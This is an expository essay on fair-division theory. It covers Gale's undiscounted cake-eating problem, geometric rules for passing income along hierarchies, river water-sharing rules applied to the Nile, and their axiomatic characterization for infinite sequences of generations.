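In a different cake problem, from economics, the agents are periods of time. A planner has one cake that neither grows nor spoils, and chooses how much to eat in each of infinitely many periods. Utility is the same function *u* in every period, and each extra bite in a period adds less utility than the one before. The planner doesn't discount, so a unit of utility counts equally whenever it occurs. Dutta (1991), in *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan*, credits the example to David Gale (1967).

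If the planner cares only about the first *T* periods, the best plan is to eat 1/*T* in each, because equal portions give the most total utility. As *T* grows, each portion shrinks towards zero, so the limiting plan is to eat nothing, just as the CEA awards shrank towards zero for the claims 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

With no last period, total utility may be infinite, so the planner needs another way to compare plans. Gale (1968), in *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development*, says that one plan overtakes another if its running total of utility is larger from some period onwards. In the cake problem, every plan is overtaken by some other plan. Eating some cake overtakes eating none. Any plan that does include eating cake must have two periods with different amounts, because eating the same positive amount forever would take more than the whole cake. Replacing both amounts with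 their average raises the running total from the later of the two periods onwards. For example, suppose *u* is the square root and the plan is to eat 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Eating 3/8 in each of the first two periods instead raises their combined utility from about 1.207 to 1.225 and leaves later periods unchanged.

The difficulty remains even if total utility is always finite. Suppose *u*(*c*) = log(1 + *c*), using the natural logarithm. Eating the whole cake in one period gives a total of 0.693, while dividing it equally over ten periods gives 0.953 and over a hundred gives 0.995. The total can get as close to 1 as the planner likes but never reaches it, because log(1 + *c*) is less than *c* for every positive *c*. There is no best plan because a more equal division is always better, but the cake can't be divided equally among infinitely many periods. If utility were proportional to consumption,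 every plan that used the whole cake would be equally good.

Dutta warns that a planner who checks only whether the choice of horizon matters could miss this problem. The best plans for 1,000 and 1,001 periods are almost identical in every period they share, but both are close to the worst plan. Dutta also reports theorems by Brock (1971) and Mitra (1983) showing that, in models with one good, the best finite plans approach the best plan for the endless future if one exists. If none exists, the limit of the finite plans may be useless.

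Discounting restores a unique best plan. If *u* is the square root and each period's utility counts 90% as much as the previous period's, the planner eats 19% of the total in the first period and 81% of the previous amount in each later period. This plan favours earlier periods, which an impartial ranking of streams would not allow. As the discount factor approaches 1, the first portion shrinks to zero, and at 1 there is again no unique best plan.

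Competition can also produce a definite outcome. Mitra and Sorger (2015), in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, study several players who eat from the same cake and do not discount the future. With three players and square-root utility, their conditions give an equilibrium in which each player eats a quarter of the remaining cake each period. If one player saves some cake, the other two eat half of it next period, and this loss has the same effect as discounting.

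This equilibrium is worse for every player than an agreement they could reach. Each player eats 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, for a total utility of 1. If each instead ate 1/36 in each of twelve periods, they would use the same amount of cake and each get a utility of 2.

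## Which rules are consistent when agents stand in a sequence?

Consistency assumes that agents leave once they have received their awards. This assumption fits creditors, but a country that has drawn its water from a river stays on the river. Under an axiom that Dietzenbacher and colleagues call partial-implementation invariance, all agents stay. After some agents receive what the rule awards them, their claims are set to zero and the endowment is reduced by the total they received. The rule must then give the other agents the same awards as before.

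Because nobody leaves, partial-implementation invariance doesn't require a rule to treat groups of different sizes alike. Dietzenbacher and colleagues describe a rule that divides proportionally among up to three agents and uses CEA for four or more. Suppose four agents claim 100, 100, 200 and 300 from an endowment of 200, so each gets 50. If the first agent collects 50 and stays with a claim of zero, there are still four agents, and CEA gives the others 50 each. If the first agent leaves instead, the rule divides the remaining 150 proportionally, into 25, 50 and 75. The rule therefore satisfies partial-implementation invariance but not consistency.

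Every consistent rule satisfies partial-implementation invariance, since removing the paid agents leads to the same smaller problem whether or not their claims are first set to zero. The converse also requires null claims consistency, under which agents who claim nothing can leave without changing anyone else's award. A rule that satisfies both axioms is consistent, because neither setting a paid agent's claim to zero nor then removing that agent changes the other agents' awards.

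### Passing income along a line

Each agent in a line produces an income, and the total is divided among them. Some of each agent's income may pass to agents further along, so the division can depend on the agents' order, though not on their names. In a chain of command, the first agent has the lowest rank, the last is the boss, and income passes upwards. Along a river, the first country is the furthest upstream, and each country's income is the water that enters the river on its territory.

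A geometric rule has a share λ between 0 and 1. Each agent keeps the share λ of its own income plus whatever the previous agent passed to it, and passes on the rest. The last agent keeps everything it has. If *rᵢ* is agent *i*'s income and *xᵢ* its award, then for every agent except the last,

*xᵢ* = λ(*rᵢ* + *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the amount passed to agent *i*. The first agent has *p₁* = 0, and each later agent receives *pᵢ* = *rᵢ₋₁* + *pᵢ₋₁* − *xᵢ₋₁*.

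Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture*, use the example of three agents with incomes of 12, 6 and 12. If λ is ½, agent 1 keeps 6 and passes on 6. Agent 2 then has 12 and does the same, so agent 3 ends up with 18. Agents 1 and 2 each end up with 6, although agent 1 earned twice as much. The table compares this division with some others.

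| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer (λ = 1) | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Geometric, λ = ½ | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Full transfer (λ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Serial: split each income equally among its producer and all later agents | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Keep half of one's own income, and give the rest to the last agent | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Keep up to 5, and pass on the rest | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Hougaard and colleagues prove that the geometric rules are the only ones that satisfy four axioms, for rules that balance and ignore names:

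- **Lowest rank consistency.** If the first agent leaves with its award, and whatever it did not take is added to the second agent's income, the other awards do not change.
- **Highest rank revenue independence.** The last agent's income does not affect anyone else's award.
- **Highest rank splitting neutrality.** If the last agent brings in a newcomer above it and splits its income with the newcomer, nobody else's award changes.
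- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all incomes by the same positive number multiplies all awards by it.

The last three rules in the table each violate one of these axioms. Under the serial rule, a newcomer at the top would reduce agent 1's award from 4 to 3, since four people would share the income of 12. If agents keep half of their own income and agent 1 leaves with 6, agent 2's income becomes 12 and its award rises from 3 to 6. The rule that lets everyone keep up to 5 violates scale invariance, because agent 1 would still get 5 if all incomes doubled.

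One rule that violates only the independence axiom goes through the agents in order. Each agent keeps everything it has if the agents above it together earn at least that much, and otherwise passes everything on. In the example, each agent keeps its own income, but if the boss earned nothing, agents 1 and 2 would get nothing.

### From one agent to many

With one agent, balance means the agent receives its own income. With two, the first agent's award cannot depend on the boss's income, so it is the same as if the boss earned nothing. In that case only the first agent's income would be divided, so the award cannot exceed that income. The award is therefore some fraction of the first agent's income, and scale invariance makes this fraction the same for every income. The boss gets the rest of their combined income.

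An example shows how the rule for two agents extends to three. Suppose λ is ½ for two agents and their incomes are 12 and 18, so the first agent gets 6. Now suppose the boss splits the 18 with a newcomer, so that the incomes are 12, 6 and 12. By splitting neutrality, the first agent still gets 6. If the first agent leaves with 6, the other 6 of its income goes to the second agent, whose income rises to 12. The two remaining agents then have incomes of 12 each, so they get 6 and 18. Lowest rank consistency requires that they get the same amounts in the three-agent problem.

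The same two steps work for a line of any length. Merging everyone above the first agent gives a two-agent problem, which determines the first agent's award. Removing that agent then leaves a shorter line.

Scale invariance enters only in the two-agent step. Without it, an agent's award may be any amount between zero and what it has, as long as the award depends only on what it has. Examples are the rule that lets everyone keep up to 5 and a progressive tax, under which each agent would pass on a larger fraction when it has more. Hougaard and colleagues remark that an axiom that appears to concern only monetary units therefore has normative consequences. As with the fixed minimum in claims problems, a change of currency is no reason to reject such rules.

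Another axiom can replace scale invariance and also determine λ. Suppose there are two agents and only the first earns anything. Hougaard and colleagues consider splitting the income equally, because they imagine the boss as an owner without whom there would be no income. Only the geometric rule with λ = ½ satisfies this requirement and the other three axioms.

### Countries along a river

In Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2026), *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers*, the number of countries is fixed and water can only move downstream. The first *k* countries together can therefore never receive more than the water that enters on their territories. Three axioms characterize a larger family of geometric rules, in which each country has its own share λᵢ:

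- Scale invariance has its usual meaning.
- Upstream invariance requires that a change in one country's inflow not affect the countries upstream of it.
- Partial-implementation invariance requires that if the countries upstream of some point take their awards and their inflows become zero, while the water they left is added to the next country's inflow, the awards from that country onwards do not change.

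If water enters the river only on one country's territory, scale invariance implies that the country keeps the same fraction of it, whatever the amount. Upstream invariance implies that this fraction doesn't change when water also enters further downstream. By partial-implementation invariance, the country also keeps this fraction of any water it receives from upstream, because the rule must treat that water like the country's own inflow.

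| | Chain of command | River |
|---|---|---|
| After an award | The first agent leaves | Earlier countries stay, with no inflow |
| Later incomes | The last agent's income does not affect the others | No country's inflow affects those upstream |
| Longer lines | Splitting the last agent does not affect the others | No requirement, because the number of countries is fixed |
| Result | One share λ for everyone | A separate share for each country |

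The chain of command has a single share because its axioms compare lines of different lengths. Once the first agent leaves, the second is first in a shorter line, and splitting neutrality gives the first agent the same share in every line. These comparisons cannot be made for the river.

The serial rule's shares depend on how many countries there are, which a theorem about a fixed number of countries allows. With three countries, it is a geometric rule with shares of ⅓, ½ and 1. Country 1 keeps 4 of its 12 units and passes on 8. Country 2 then has 14 units, including its own inflow, and keeps half of them. Country 3 gets 19. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero single out the serial rule with an axiom they call neutrality: if only one country has any inflow, it must receive the average of what the countries downstream of it receive.

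To obtain a single λ instead, they add an axiom called equal sources. A river's source is the first country with a positive inflow, and the axiom requires that sources with equal inflows receive equal amounts. They concede that its appeal is questionable, since it ignores how many countries lie downstream. For example, a source with an inflow of 12 units must receive the same amount whether it has one country downstream or ten.

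The earlier *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2024) uses downstream impartiality instead of partial-implementation invariance. If one country's inflow rises, downstream countries with equal inflows must gain equally. Each country then keeps a share of its own inflow and divides the rest equally among all the countries below it. Suppose there are four countries, only the first has water, and it keeps half of its 12 units. Downstream impartiality gives 6, 2, 2 and 2, while the geometric rule with λ = ½ gives 6, 3, 1½ and 1½. The first rule violates partial-implementation invariance because, once country 1 has taken its 6 units, the other 6 count as country 2's inflow, and country 2 would keep 3 of them instead of 2.

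Only a small family of rules satisfies both axioms. In these rules, every country upstream of some point keeps all its water, the country at that point keeps any share, and the countries below it follow the serial rule. The choice between the axioms depends on whether water that arrives from upstream should be treated the same as water that enters at home. Neither axiom refers to a last country, and *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income* (Algaba, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of partial-implementation invariance for an infinite sequence of generations.

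These rules correspond to principles that states invoke in disputes over water. The no-transfer rule matches absolute territorial sovereignty, also called the Harmon doctrine, under which a country may use all the water that enters the river on its territory. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero use the full-transfer rule to represent unlimited territorial integrity, which forbids a country to alter the natural flow to its neighbours. They interpret the geometric rules between these two as versions of the limited sovereignty in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which lets states exploit their own resources but makes them responsible for damage elsewhere.

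They also apply the rules to the Nile, adjusted because Ethiopia's water joins the river from a separate branch. About 104 cubic kilometres of water enter the river each year in the six countries they study, half of it in Ethiopia and none in Egypt. Egypt receives about 66 cubic kilometres. The geometric rule with λ = ½ would give it 21, and the no-transfer rule would give it nothing. A geometric rule reproduces the actual division if Tanzania keeps 26% of the water available to it, Uganda 2%, South Sudan 1%, Ethiopia 17% and Sudan 26%.

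Any single feasible division along a line fits some geometric rule, because each country's share can be set to the fraction it actually keeps, so this fit is not evidence that the Nile agreements follow the axioms. The axioms can be tested only when the inflows change. For example, if Ethiopia's inflow fell by 10 cubic kilometres and the shares stayed the same, Ethiopia would lose 1.7, Sudan about 2.2 and Egypt about 6.1, while the three countries on the other branch would lose nothing.

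### Chains that grow

So far the agents and their incomes have been fixed, but in many organizations the division affects who joins. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency once ran a contest to see how fast crowds could solve a hard location problem. The winning team, from MIT, promised half the reward for a task to whoever solved it, a quarter to the person who recruited the solver, an eighth to that person's recruiter, and so on. If the person at the top keeps what is left, this is the geometric rule with λ = ½.

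Hougaard and colleagues give a simple model in which the same λ is best for the boss. Each agent earns 1, and the probability that an agent finds a subordinate equals λ, because people are more willing to join if they keep more. The *t*-th subordinate exists with probability λ*ᵗ*, and a fraction (1 − λ)*ᵗ* of its income reaches the boss. The boss's expected transfers are therefore largest when λ(1 − λ) is largest, which happens at λ = ½, and they then total ⅓.

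That calculation compares geometric rules only with each other. *Optimal Management of Evolving Hierarchies* (Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2018) allows any scheme of upward transfers. An initiator pays to search for a first recruit, who brings in an income of 1 and pays to search for the next, and so on until a search fails. Spending more raises the probability of success but never makes it certain. Among these schemes, total expected value is highest when each recruit's whole income goes to their recruiter. The initiator does best by splitting each later recruit's income in a fixed ratio between the recruiter and the initiator.

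In one of their examples, a search that costs *x* succeeds with probability √*x*/(¼ + √*x*). If recruiters receive the whole income of their recruits, each agent spends about 0.12 and succeeds 58% of the time, and the expected value of the hierarchy, net of search costs, is about 2.1. A planner choosing everyone's spending would set it at 0.25, which raises the success rate to 67% and the value to 2.25. Agents spend too little because they receive none of the income of any further recruits their own recruits bring in.

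*Successive Incentives* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) also allows payments down the chain, including a jackpot for the last person to succeed, but the simple schemes remain optimal. Giving every successful agent one unit achieves the highest total value possible in equilibrium, and a planner can do this without knowing the probabilities of success. The initiator does best by paying each successful agent a fixed fraction of a unit and keeping the rest, but needs to know those probabilities to choose the fraction.

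Neither scheme is geometric, because income skips the people between the recruiter and the initiator. For incomes of 12, 6 and 12, the scheme that pays only recruiters gives 0, 12 and 18. If agent 1 leaves with nothing, its 12 units are added to agent 2's income and go to the boss, so the other two awards change to 0 and 30. The scheme violates lowest rank consistency because it depends on who originally earned the money. The work on incentives therefore gives little support to the argument for geometric rules from consistency.

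### Should position matter?

If three agents each earn 10 and λ is ½, they receive 5, 7½ and 17½. The first agent can object that the last agent's position in the line doesn't justify receiving more than three times as much for the same work.

No change in λ short of abandoning transfers can fully answer this objection. Arribillaga, Moreno-Ternero and Neme (2026), in *Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture when agents have needs*, show that only the no-transfer rule satisfies both equal treatment of equals and independence from the last agent's characteristics. When income is the only characteristic, the proof is short:

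- The other agents together never receive more than they earn. If they did, they would still do so when the boss earned nothing, which is impossible.
- The boss therefore always gets at least the boss's own income.
- Now change the boss's income to equal agent *i*'s. By independence, agent *i*'s award stays the same, and by equal treatment it equals the boss's award, which is at least that income.
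- Everyone therefore gets at least what they earn, and by balance nobody can get more.

The opposite view, that a higher position should never mean a smaller award, leads to the other extreme. Hougaard and colleagues prove that only the full-transfer rule satisfies both this requirement and splitting neutrality. If some subordinate received a positive amount, the boss could bring in so many newcomers that there would not be enough to give each of them that amount.

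Whether position justifies a larger share depends on what it represents. In a firm, position may represent ownership, which Moulin would call an exogenous right, or the work of recruiting and supervising others, which would justify a larger share as a reward. If it represents only seniority, there is no good reply to the first agent's objection within the model, because the axioms protect subordinates from changes at the top but do not justify moving income towards the top.

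On a river, the objection also applies to the no-transfer rule. Ethiopia and Egypt are not responsible for how much rain they get, so letting each country keep its inflow also rewards position. Because water moves only downstream, equal division may be physically impossible. With inflows of 12, 6 and 12, the first two countries cannot have 10 each, because only 18 units enter above the third. But this constraint doesn't justify a larger share for the last country when equal division is possible. If 30 units enter in the first of three countries, the serial rule gives each country 10, while the geometric rule with λ = ¼ gives them about 7.5, 5.6 and 16.9. The last country gets three times as much as the second only because it has nobody to pass water to.

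Arribillaga and colleagues limit how much the first agents can lose by guaranteeing each agent enough to cover its needs, which they assume do not exceed its income. Only the surplus, the income above those needs, can pass down the line. With λ = ½ and incomes of 12, 6 and 12, as in the earlier example, needs of 8, 4 and 6 change the awards from 6, 6 and 18 to 10, 6 and 14. Their characterization adds this guarantee to the 2017 axioms, extends the two axioms about the last agent to cover needs, and replaces scale invariance with linearity in two-agent problems. Agents with the same income and needs can still receive different awards, because the surplus moves in only one direction.

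## Do those rules survive an endless sequence of generations?

Every line in the previous section had a last agent, who kept whatever reached the end. Algaba and colleagues study a line with no first or last agent. Its agents are generations, one for each integer, so every generation has infinitely many ancestors and descendants. Generation *i* has an income *rᵢ*, which may be zero, and a rule turns the stream of incomes into a stream of awards.

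The model assumes that total income across all past and future generations is finite. Only finitely many generations can therefore earn more than any given positive amount, so the model excludes a stream in which every generation earns 1.

### Rules with no starting point

In a finite line, a geometric rule starts with the first agent and works forwards. With an endless past there is nowhere to start, so the definition has to add up what reaches each generation from all the earlier ones. Let λᵢ, between 0 and 1, be the retention share of generation *i*, which is the fraction of what it has that it keeps. The amount available to generation *i* is

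*aᵢ* = *rᵢ* + (1 − λᵢ₋₁)*rᵢ₋₁* + (1 − λᵢ₋₁)(1 − λᵢ₋₂)*rᵢ₋₂* + …,

and its award is λᵢ*aᵢ*. Each term is the income of one earlier generation, less what that generation and its successors have kept. The sum is finite because it can't exceed the total income.

Suppose generation 0 earns 1, nobody else earns anything, and every generation keeps half of what it has.

| Generation | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
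|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Available | 0 | 1 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ |
| Award | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | 1/16 |

The awards continue to halve and add up to 1. If the line ended at generation 3, that generation would keep its whole ⅛, and nothing else in the table would change.

### Five axioms

Algaba and colleagues characterize the geometric rules with five axioms. Two of them, feasibility and scale invariance, have their usual meanings, with total income as the endowment. The other three are:

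- **Independence of a future income.** If one generation's income changes, the awards of earlier generations stay the same.
- **Consistency.** Pick any generation *j*. Let all earlier generations take their awards, set their incomes to zero, and add whatever they left to the income of generation *j*. The awards of generation *j* and its successors stay the same.
- **Continuity.** If the differences between two income streams have a small enough sum, the differences between their awards also have a small sum.

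The consistency axiom is partial-implementation invariance for generations.

In the example, the rule is consistent at generation 1. After generation 0 takes its award of ½, the other ½ becomes generation 1's income, and nobody else has any income. The rule then gives generation 1 half of that ½, which is ¼, and generation 2 gets ⅛, the same amounts as before.

Under the axiom, what the past has left over is past incomes minus past awards. When incomes are summable, this difference always equals what a generation inherits, but it may not when their total is infinite. Suppose every generation earned 1 and kept half of what it had. Each would inherit 1, add its own 1, keep 1 and pass on 1. All earlier generations would have received exactly what they earned, so the difference would be 0, even though generation 0 inherits 1. Generation 0 would then count as having only its own income, and its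 award would fall from 1 to ½.

### From a single earner to every stream

The main theorem is that a rule satisfies all five axioms if and only if it is geometric, with any retention share between 0 and 1 for each generation.

Showing that geometric rules satisfy the axioms is mostly arithmetic. A geometric rule is consistent because the amount available to a generation is already its own income plus whatever its predecessors left. For continuity, suppose the absolute differences between two income streams are themselves treated as an income stream. The rule then gives each generation an award at least as large as the absolute difference between its two original awards. By feasibility, these new awards sum to at most the total income difference, so the total difference between the original awards is also at most that amount.

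To prove the other direction, we first show that the awards before generation *j* stay the same even if infinitely many incomes change from *j* onwards. Independence guarantees this for a change in one future income, and therefore for any finite number of changes made one at a time. If we make the infinitely many changes in order, the awards before *j* stay the same at every stage. The sum of the remaining changes tends to zero, so the partly changed streams approach the fully changed one. By continuity, the awards before *j* are the same there too.

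The proof then takes three steps.

**Step 1.** Suppose generation *i* earns one unit and every other generation earns nothing. Let λᵢ be generation *i*'s award. Feasibility implies that λᵢ is between 0 and 1.

**Step 2: streams with a first earner.** The generations before the first earner get nothing. Their awards don't depend on later incomes, so they are the same as if nobody earned anything, in which case feasibility requires every award to be zero. The first earner's award doesn't depend on later incomes either, so by scale invariance it is λᵢ times that generation's income. Suppose we know the awards of everyone before some later generation *i*. If they all take those awards, generation *i* becomes the first earner in a new stream, with an income equal to the amount available to it. Its award in the new stream is λᵢ times that amount, and by consistency its award in the original stream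 is the same. Repeating this argument gives the award of every later generation.

**Step 3: streams with no first earner.** If we remove all incomes before generation −*m*, Step 2 covers the remaining stream, so the rule gives the geometric awards. As *m* grows, the sum of the removed incomes tends to zero, so the shortened streams approach the full one. The rule and the geometric rule are both continuous, so they also agree on the full stream.

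For example, suppose generations 0, −1, −2 and so on earn ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and each keeps half of what it has. If we count only generation 0's own income, its award is ¼. Adding generation −1's income raises the award to 5/16, and adding generation −2's raises it to 21/64. The awards approach ⅓, which is what generation 0 gets from the full stream.

Continuity makes the last step short, but we could also prove it using consistency. By consistency and Step 2, every generation's award is its retention share of the sum of its own income and whatever its predecessors left. For any *m*, part of what is available today comes from incomes earned in the last *m* generations, and this part follows the geometric formula. The rest comes from what was available *m* generations ago, which cannot exceed everything earned up to then. That total tends to zero as *m* grows, so only the geometric part remains.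 The theorem therefore needs continuity only for the preliminary point, which rules out awards that depend on infinitely many future incomes at once.

This problem cannot arise in Martínez and Moreno-Ternero's finite theorem for rivers, because there are only finitely many countries downstream. The theorem therefore doesn't assume continuity.

### Is each axiom necessary?

To show that no axiom is redundant, Algaba and colleagues look for rules that violate one axiom and satisfy the other four. Three of their examples work. In the first two, every generation except 0 and 1 keeps its own income.

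- Generation 0 gets the smaller of the first two incomes, *r₀* and *r₁*, and generation 1 gets the larger. This violates independence, because generation 0's award can fall when generation 1 earns less.
- Generation 0 keeps *r₀*²/(1 + *r₀*) and passes the rest to generation 1. It keeps half of an income of 1 but nine-tenths of an income of 9, which violates scale invariance.
- Each generation gets a quarter of its own income and a quarter of each of the two incomes before it. If only generation 0 earns 1, generation 1 gets ¼. But once generation 0 has taken its ¼, generation 1 has ¾ and gets only 3/16, which violates consistency.

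Their example for continuity needs a correction, because it violates consistency as well as continuity. It uses a retention share of ½ if finitely many generations have an income, and otherwise everyone keeps their own. Suppose generations 0, −1, −2, … earn ½, ¼, ⅛, …. There are infinitely many earners, so generation 0 keeps its ½. Once the earlier generations have taken their awards, nothing is left over and generation 0 is the only earner. The retention share is then ½, so generation 0's award falls to ¼.

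Making the choice depend on the future fixes the problem. If infinitely many generations after generation 0 have an income, everyone keeps their own income. Otherwise, the rule uses a share of ½. Neither paying off the past nor changing a single income affects which case applies. Both cases use geometric rules, so the combined rule satisfies consistency, independence, feasibility and scale invariance.

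The rule isn't continuous, because removing negligible incomes can halve what a generation keeps. If generations 0, 1, 2 and so on earn 1, ½, ¼ and so on, generation 0 keeps its whole income. If we remove all incomes after generation *m*, generation 0 keeps only ½, even when *m* is so large that the removed incomes are negligible.

The example for feasibility, a rule that doubles every income, also violates consistency. It turns incomes of 1 and 3 into awards of 2 and 6, but once the first earner has taken 2, only 2 is left for the other, and doubling that gives 4 instead of 6. If consistency also requires that the remaining stream have no negative incomes, feasibility is redundant. The incomes up to and including any generation must then cover all awards before it, and taking the limit over later and later generations shows that total income covers total awards.

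### Income that nobody consumes

Feasibility allows a rule to waste income, and an endless line can waste income even though no generation ever throws any away. After generation *i* and its successors have each taken their share, the fraction of generation *i*'s income that is still unspent tends to

(1 − λᵢ)(1 − λᵢ₊₁)(1 − λᵢ₊₂)….

Algaba and colleagues show that a geometric rule is balanced if and only if this infinite product is zero for every generation.

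A simpler, equivalent test is to add up the retention shares of generations 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule is balanced exactly when the sum is infinite. Since 1 − λ is never more than exp(−λ), the unspent fraction is at most exp(−*s*), where *s* is the sum of the shares so far, and it tends to zero if *s* grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the shares from some generation onwards add up to less than ½. Each of these generations takes its share of an amount no larger than the income of the first of them, so together they consume less than half of that income.

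The table shows what happens to one unit earned by generation 1.

| Shares of generations 1, 2, 3, … | Awards | Never consumed |
|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, ½, … | ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 0 |
| ½, ⅓, ¼, … | ½, 1/6, 1/12, … | 0 |
| ¼, 1/9, 1/16, … | ¼, 1/12, 1/24, … | ½ |
| 0.39, 0.22, 0.12, … | 0.39, 0.13, 0.06, … | 1/*e*, or about 0.37 |
| 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, … | 1 |

The shares in the second and third rows both shrink to zero, but only those in the second have an infinite sum. In an example from Algaba and colleagues, a share 1/*e* of generation 1's income is never consumed. The fourth row, where generation *k* keeps 1 − exp(−1/2*ᵏ*) of what it has, leaves the same share unconsumed. Even more of the later incomes is never consumed, about 61% of generation 2's and 78% of generation 3's, because the generations that keep the largest shares come first.

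Full transfer is the extreme case. In a finite line, the last agent gets everything. In an endless line, every generation passes its whole income to the next, and nobody ever consumes any of it. This outcome is hard to predict from even a very long finite line, because the rule is balanced for any finite number of generations, and adding more only changes who gets everything.

With infinitely many successors, the serial rule also becomes full transfer. Under it, a country with *n* others downstream keeps 1/(*n* + 1) of the water available to it, and this share shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

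The problem does not arise if every generation keeps the same positive share. If each keeps half, for example, the last agent in a finite line receives less and less of a distant ancestor's income as the line grows, so in the limit no income is lost by removing the last agent.

The same kind of waste appears in models of saving. In *Infinite-horizon choice functions*, Asheim, Bossert and colleagues (2008) study a single resource that grows from one period to the next, with a first period but no last. They require time consistency, which means that later generations continue the original plan if they apply the rule to the stock they inherit. Such a plan follows an inheritance function, which determines the next period's stock from the current one. The plan is efficient if and only if the value of the remaining stock tends to zero, measured at prices that fall at the rate the resource grows.

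Suppose the initial stock is 1 and whatever a generation leaves doubles by the next period. If every generation consumes half the stock, the stock stays at 1 and everyone gets ½. If every generation consumes a quarter, consumption starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.375, then 0.5625, and so on. The stock grows without limit, but only by 50% per period, while the price of a unit halves. The value of the stock therefore tends to zero, and the plan is efficient. If nobody consumes anything, the stock doubles each period and its value stays at 1 forever, so the plan wastes the whole resource. When the resource does not grow, prices stay constant and the condition is that the stock runs down to zero, which is the balance condition for a single initial income.

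Asheim and colleagues do not assume scale invariance, so the fraction a generation leaves can depend on the size of the stock. In one of their examples, a generation with a stock of at most 1 leaves enough for the next stock to be 1½ times as large, while a generation with a larger stock leaves enough for the next to be 1⅓ times as large. The second generation therefore inherits 1.5 if the initial stock is 1, but only about 1.417 if it is 1.0625. The larger endowment reduces the second generation's consumption from 0.5 to about 0.47, which violates resource monotonicity. Geometric rules satisfy resource monotonicity because every award is a sum of incomes, each multiplied by a fixed non-negative number.

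### One share for everyone

The theorem allows each generation to have a different share. Algaba and colleagues obtain a single share for all generations by adding translation invariance, which requires that if all incomes move one generation later, all awards do too. Generation 5 then keeps as much of a unit it earns as generation 4 would keep of a unit it earned, so λ₄ = λ₅, and the same holds for every other pair of neighbouring generations. The resulting rules are balanced unless the share is zero.

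Every generation has infinitely many successors, so its position gives no reason for a different share. The axiom therefore avoids an objection to the similar axiom for rivers, equal sources, which ignores how many countries lie downstream.

Translation invariance doesn't determine the share, which greatly affects how quickly the generations consume an isolated income. With a share of ½, the earner and the next generation together consume three-quarters of it, while with a share of 1%, it takes 69 generations to consume half.

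A different axiom, idempotency, requires that applying the rule to its own awards leave them unchanged. If it failed, generations that had just completed their transfers could apply the rule again and get a different division. The idempotent geometric rules are exactly those whose shares are all 0 or 1, in any pattern. Algaba and colleagues conclude that, with the other five axioms, only the no-transfer and full-transfer rules are idempotent, which is too narrow.

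If generation *i* alone starts with one unit, it has λᵢ after the rule is applied once and λᵢ² after it is applied twice. These are equal only if λᵢ is 0 or 1. Conversely, if every share is 0 or 1, the second application changes nothing, because only generations with a share of 1 have anything after the first, and they keep all of it.

For example, suppose odd-numbered generations pass on everything and even-numbered ones keep everything. If generations 1 to 4 earn 1, 2, 3 and 4, their awards are 0, 3, 0 and 7, and applying the rule again to these awards leaves them unchanged. This rule is also balanced, so balance doesn't single out the no-transfer rule either. The conclusion is correct if we add translation invariance, which requires all shares to be equal.

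### What counts as a small change?

The continuity axiom measures the distance between two streams by adding up the differences for all generations (the taxicab norm). One could instead take the largest difference (the sup-norm) or follow each generation separately (pointwise convergence).

If a sequence of streams converges in the taxicab norm, it converges in the sup-norm, because the largest difference is at most the sum of all the differences. If it converges in the sup-norm, it converges pointwise, because no generation's difference exceeds the largest. Algaba and colleagues remark that pointwise convergence implies taxicab convergence, which reverses the relationship. Suppose generation −*m* earns 1 and nobody else earns anything. As *m* grows, each generation's income eventually becomes and stays zero, so the streams converge pointwise to the stream of zeros. They don't converge to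 it in either norm, because the sum and the largest income both stay at 1. If *m* generations instead share one unit equally, the streams converge to zero in the sup-norm, because the largest income is 1/*m*, but not in the taxicab norm, because the sum remains 1.

None of the three continuity axioms implies another in general, even though their notions of closeness are ordered by strength. Each axiom uses one notion of closeness for both incomes and awards, so a weaker notion covers more sequences of incomes but also requires less of the awards.

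With any of the three, the remaining axioms still lead to geometric rules, because the streams used in the proof converge in all three senses. The three differ in how many geometric rules are continuous. All geometric rules are continuous in the taxicab norm.

Let *Sᵢ* be the award that the formula would give generation *i* if every generation earned 1. If no income changes by more than ε, generation *i*'s award changes by at most ε*Sᵢ*. Algaba and colleagues prove that a geometric rule is continuous in the sup-norm exactly when the *Sᵢ* have a finite upper bound. With a constant positive share, every *Sᵢ* is 1. More generally, if every generation keeps at least 1% of what it has, no *Sᵢ* exceeds 100.

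A rule fails this test if small amounts can accumulate. Suppose every generation before generation 0 passes on everything and generation 0 keeps everything. If each of the *m* generations before generation 0 earns 1/*m*, generation 0 receives 1, however small 1/*m* is.

Pointwise continuity is much more restrictive. Suppose every generation keeps half of what it has and passes on the rest, and only generation −*m* earns anything, an income of 2*ᵐ*. Then 1 reaches generation 0, which keeps ½. As *m* grows, each generation's income eventually becomes zero, but generation 0's award stays at ½. The same construction excludes every constant share other than 0 and 1. The only rules that remain are full transfer and those in which every generation has some ancestor that keeps everything. Such an ancestor passes nothing on, so under these rules only finitely many incomes affect any award.

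All the rules in the next table satisfy the original five axioms.

| Retention shares | Balanced | Continuous in the sup-norm | Pointwise continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ for everyone | yes | yes | no |
| 0 for everyone | no | yes | yes |
| 1 for even generations, ½ for odd ones | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 before generation 0 and for generations 0, 2, 6, 12, 20, …; 0 for the rest | yes | no | yes |
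| 1 up to generation 0, 0 afterwards | no | yes | yes |
| 0 up to generation 0, ½ afterwards | yes | no | no |

In the fourth row, the gaps between generations that keep everything are 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. Each award depends on finitely many incomes, but that number has no upper limit across generations, so small incomes can still accumulate.

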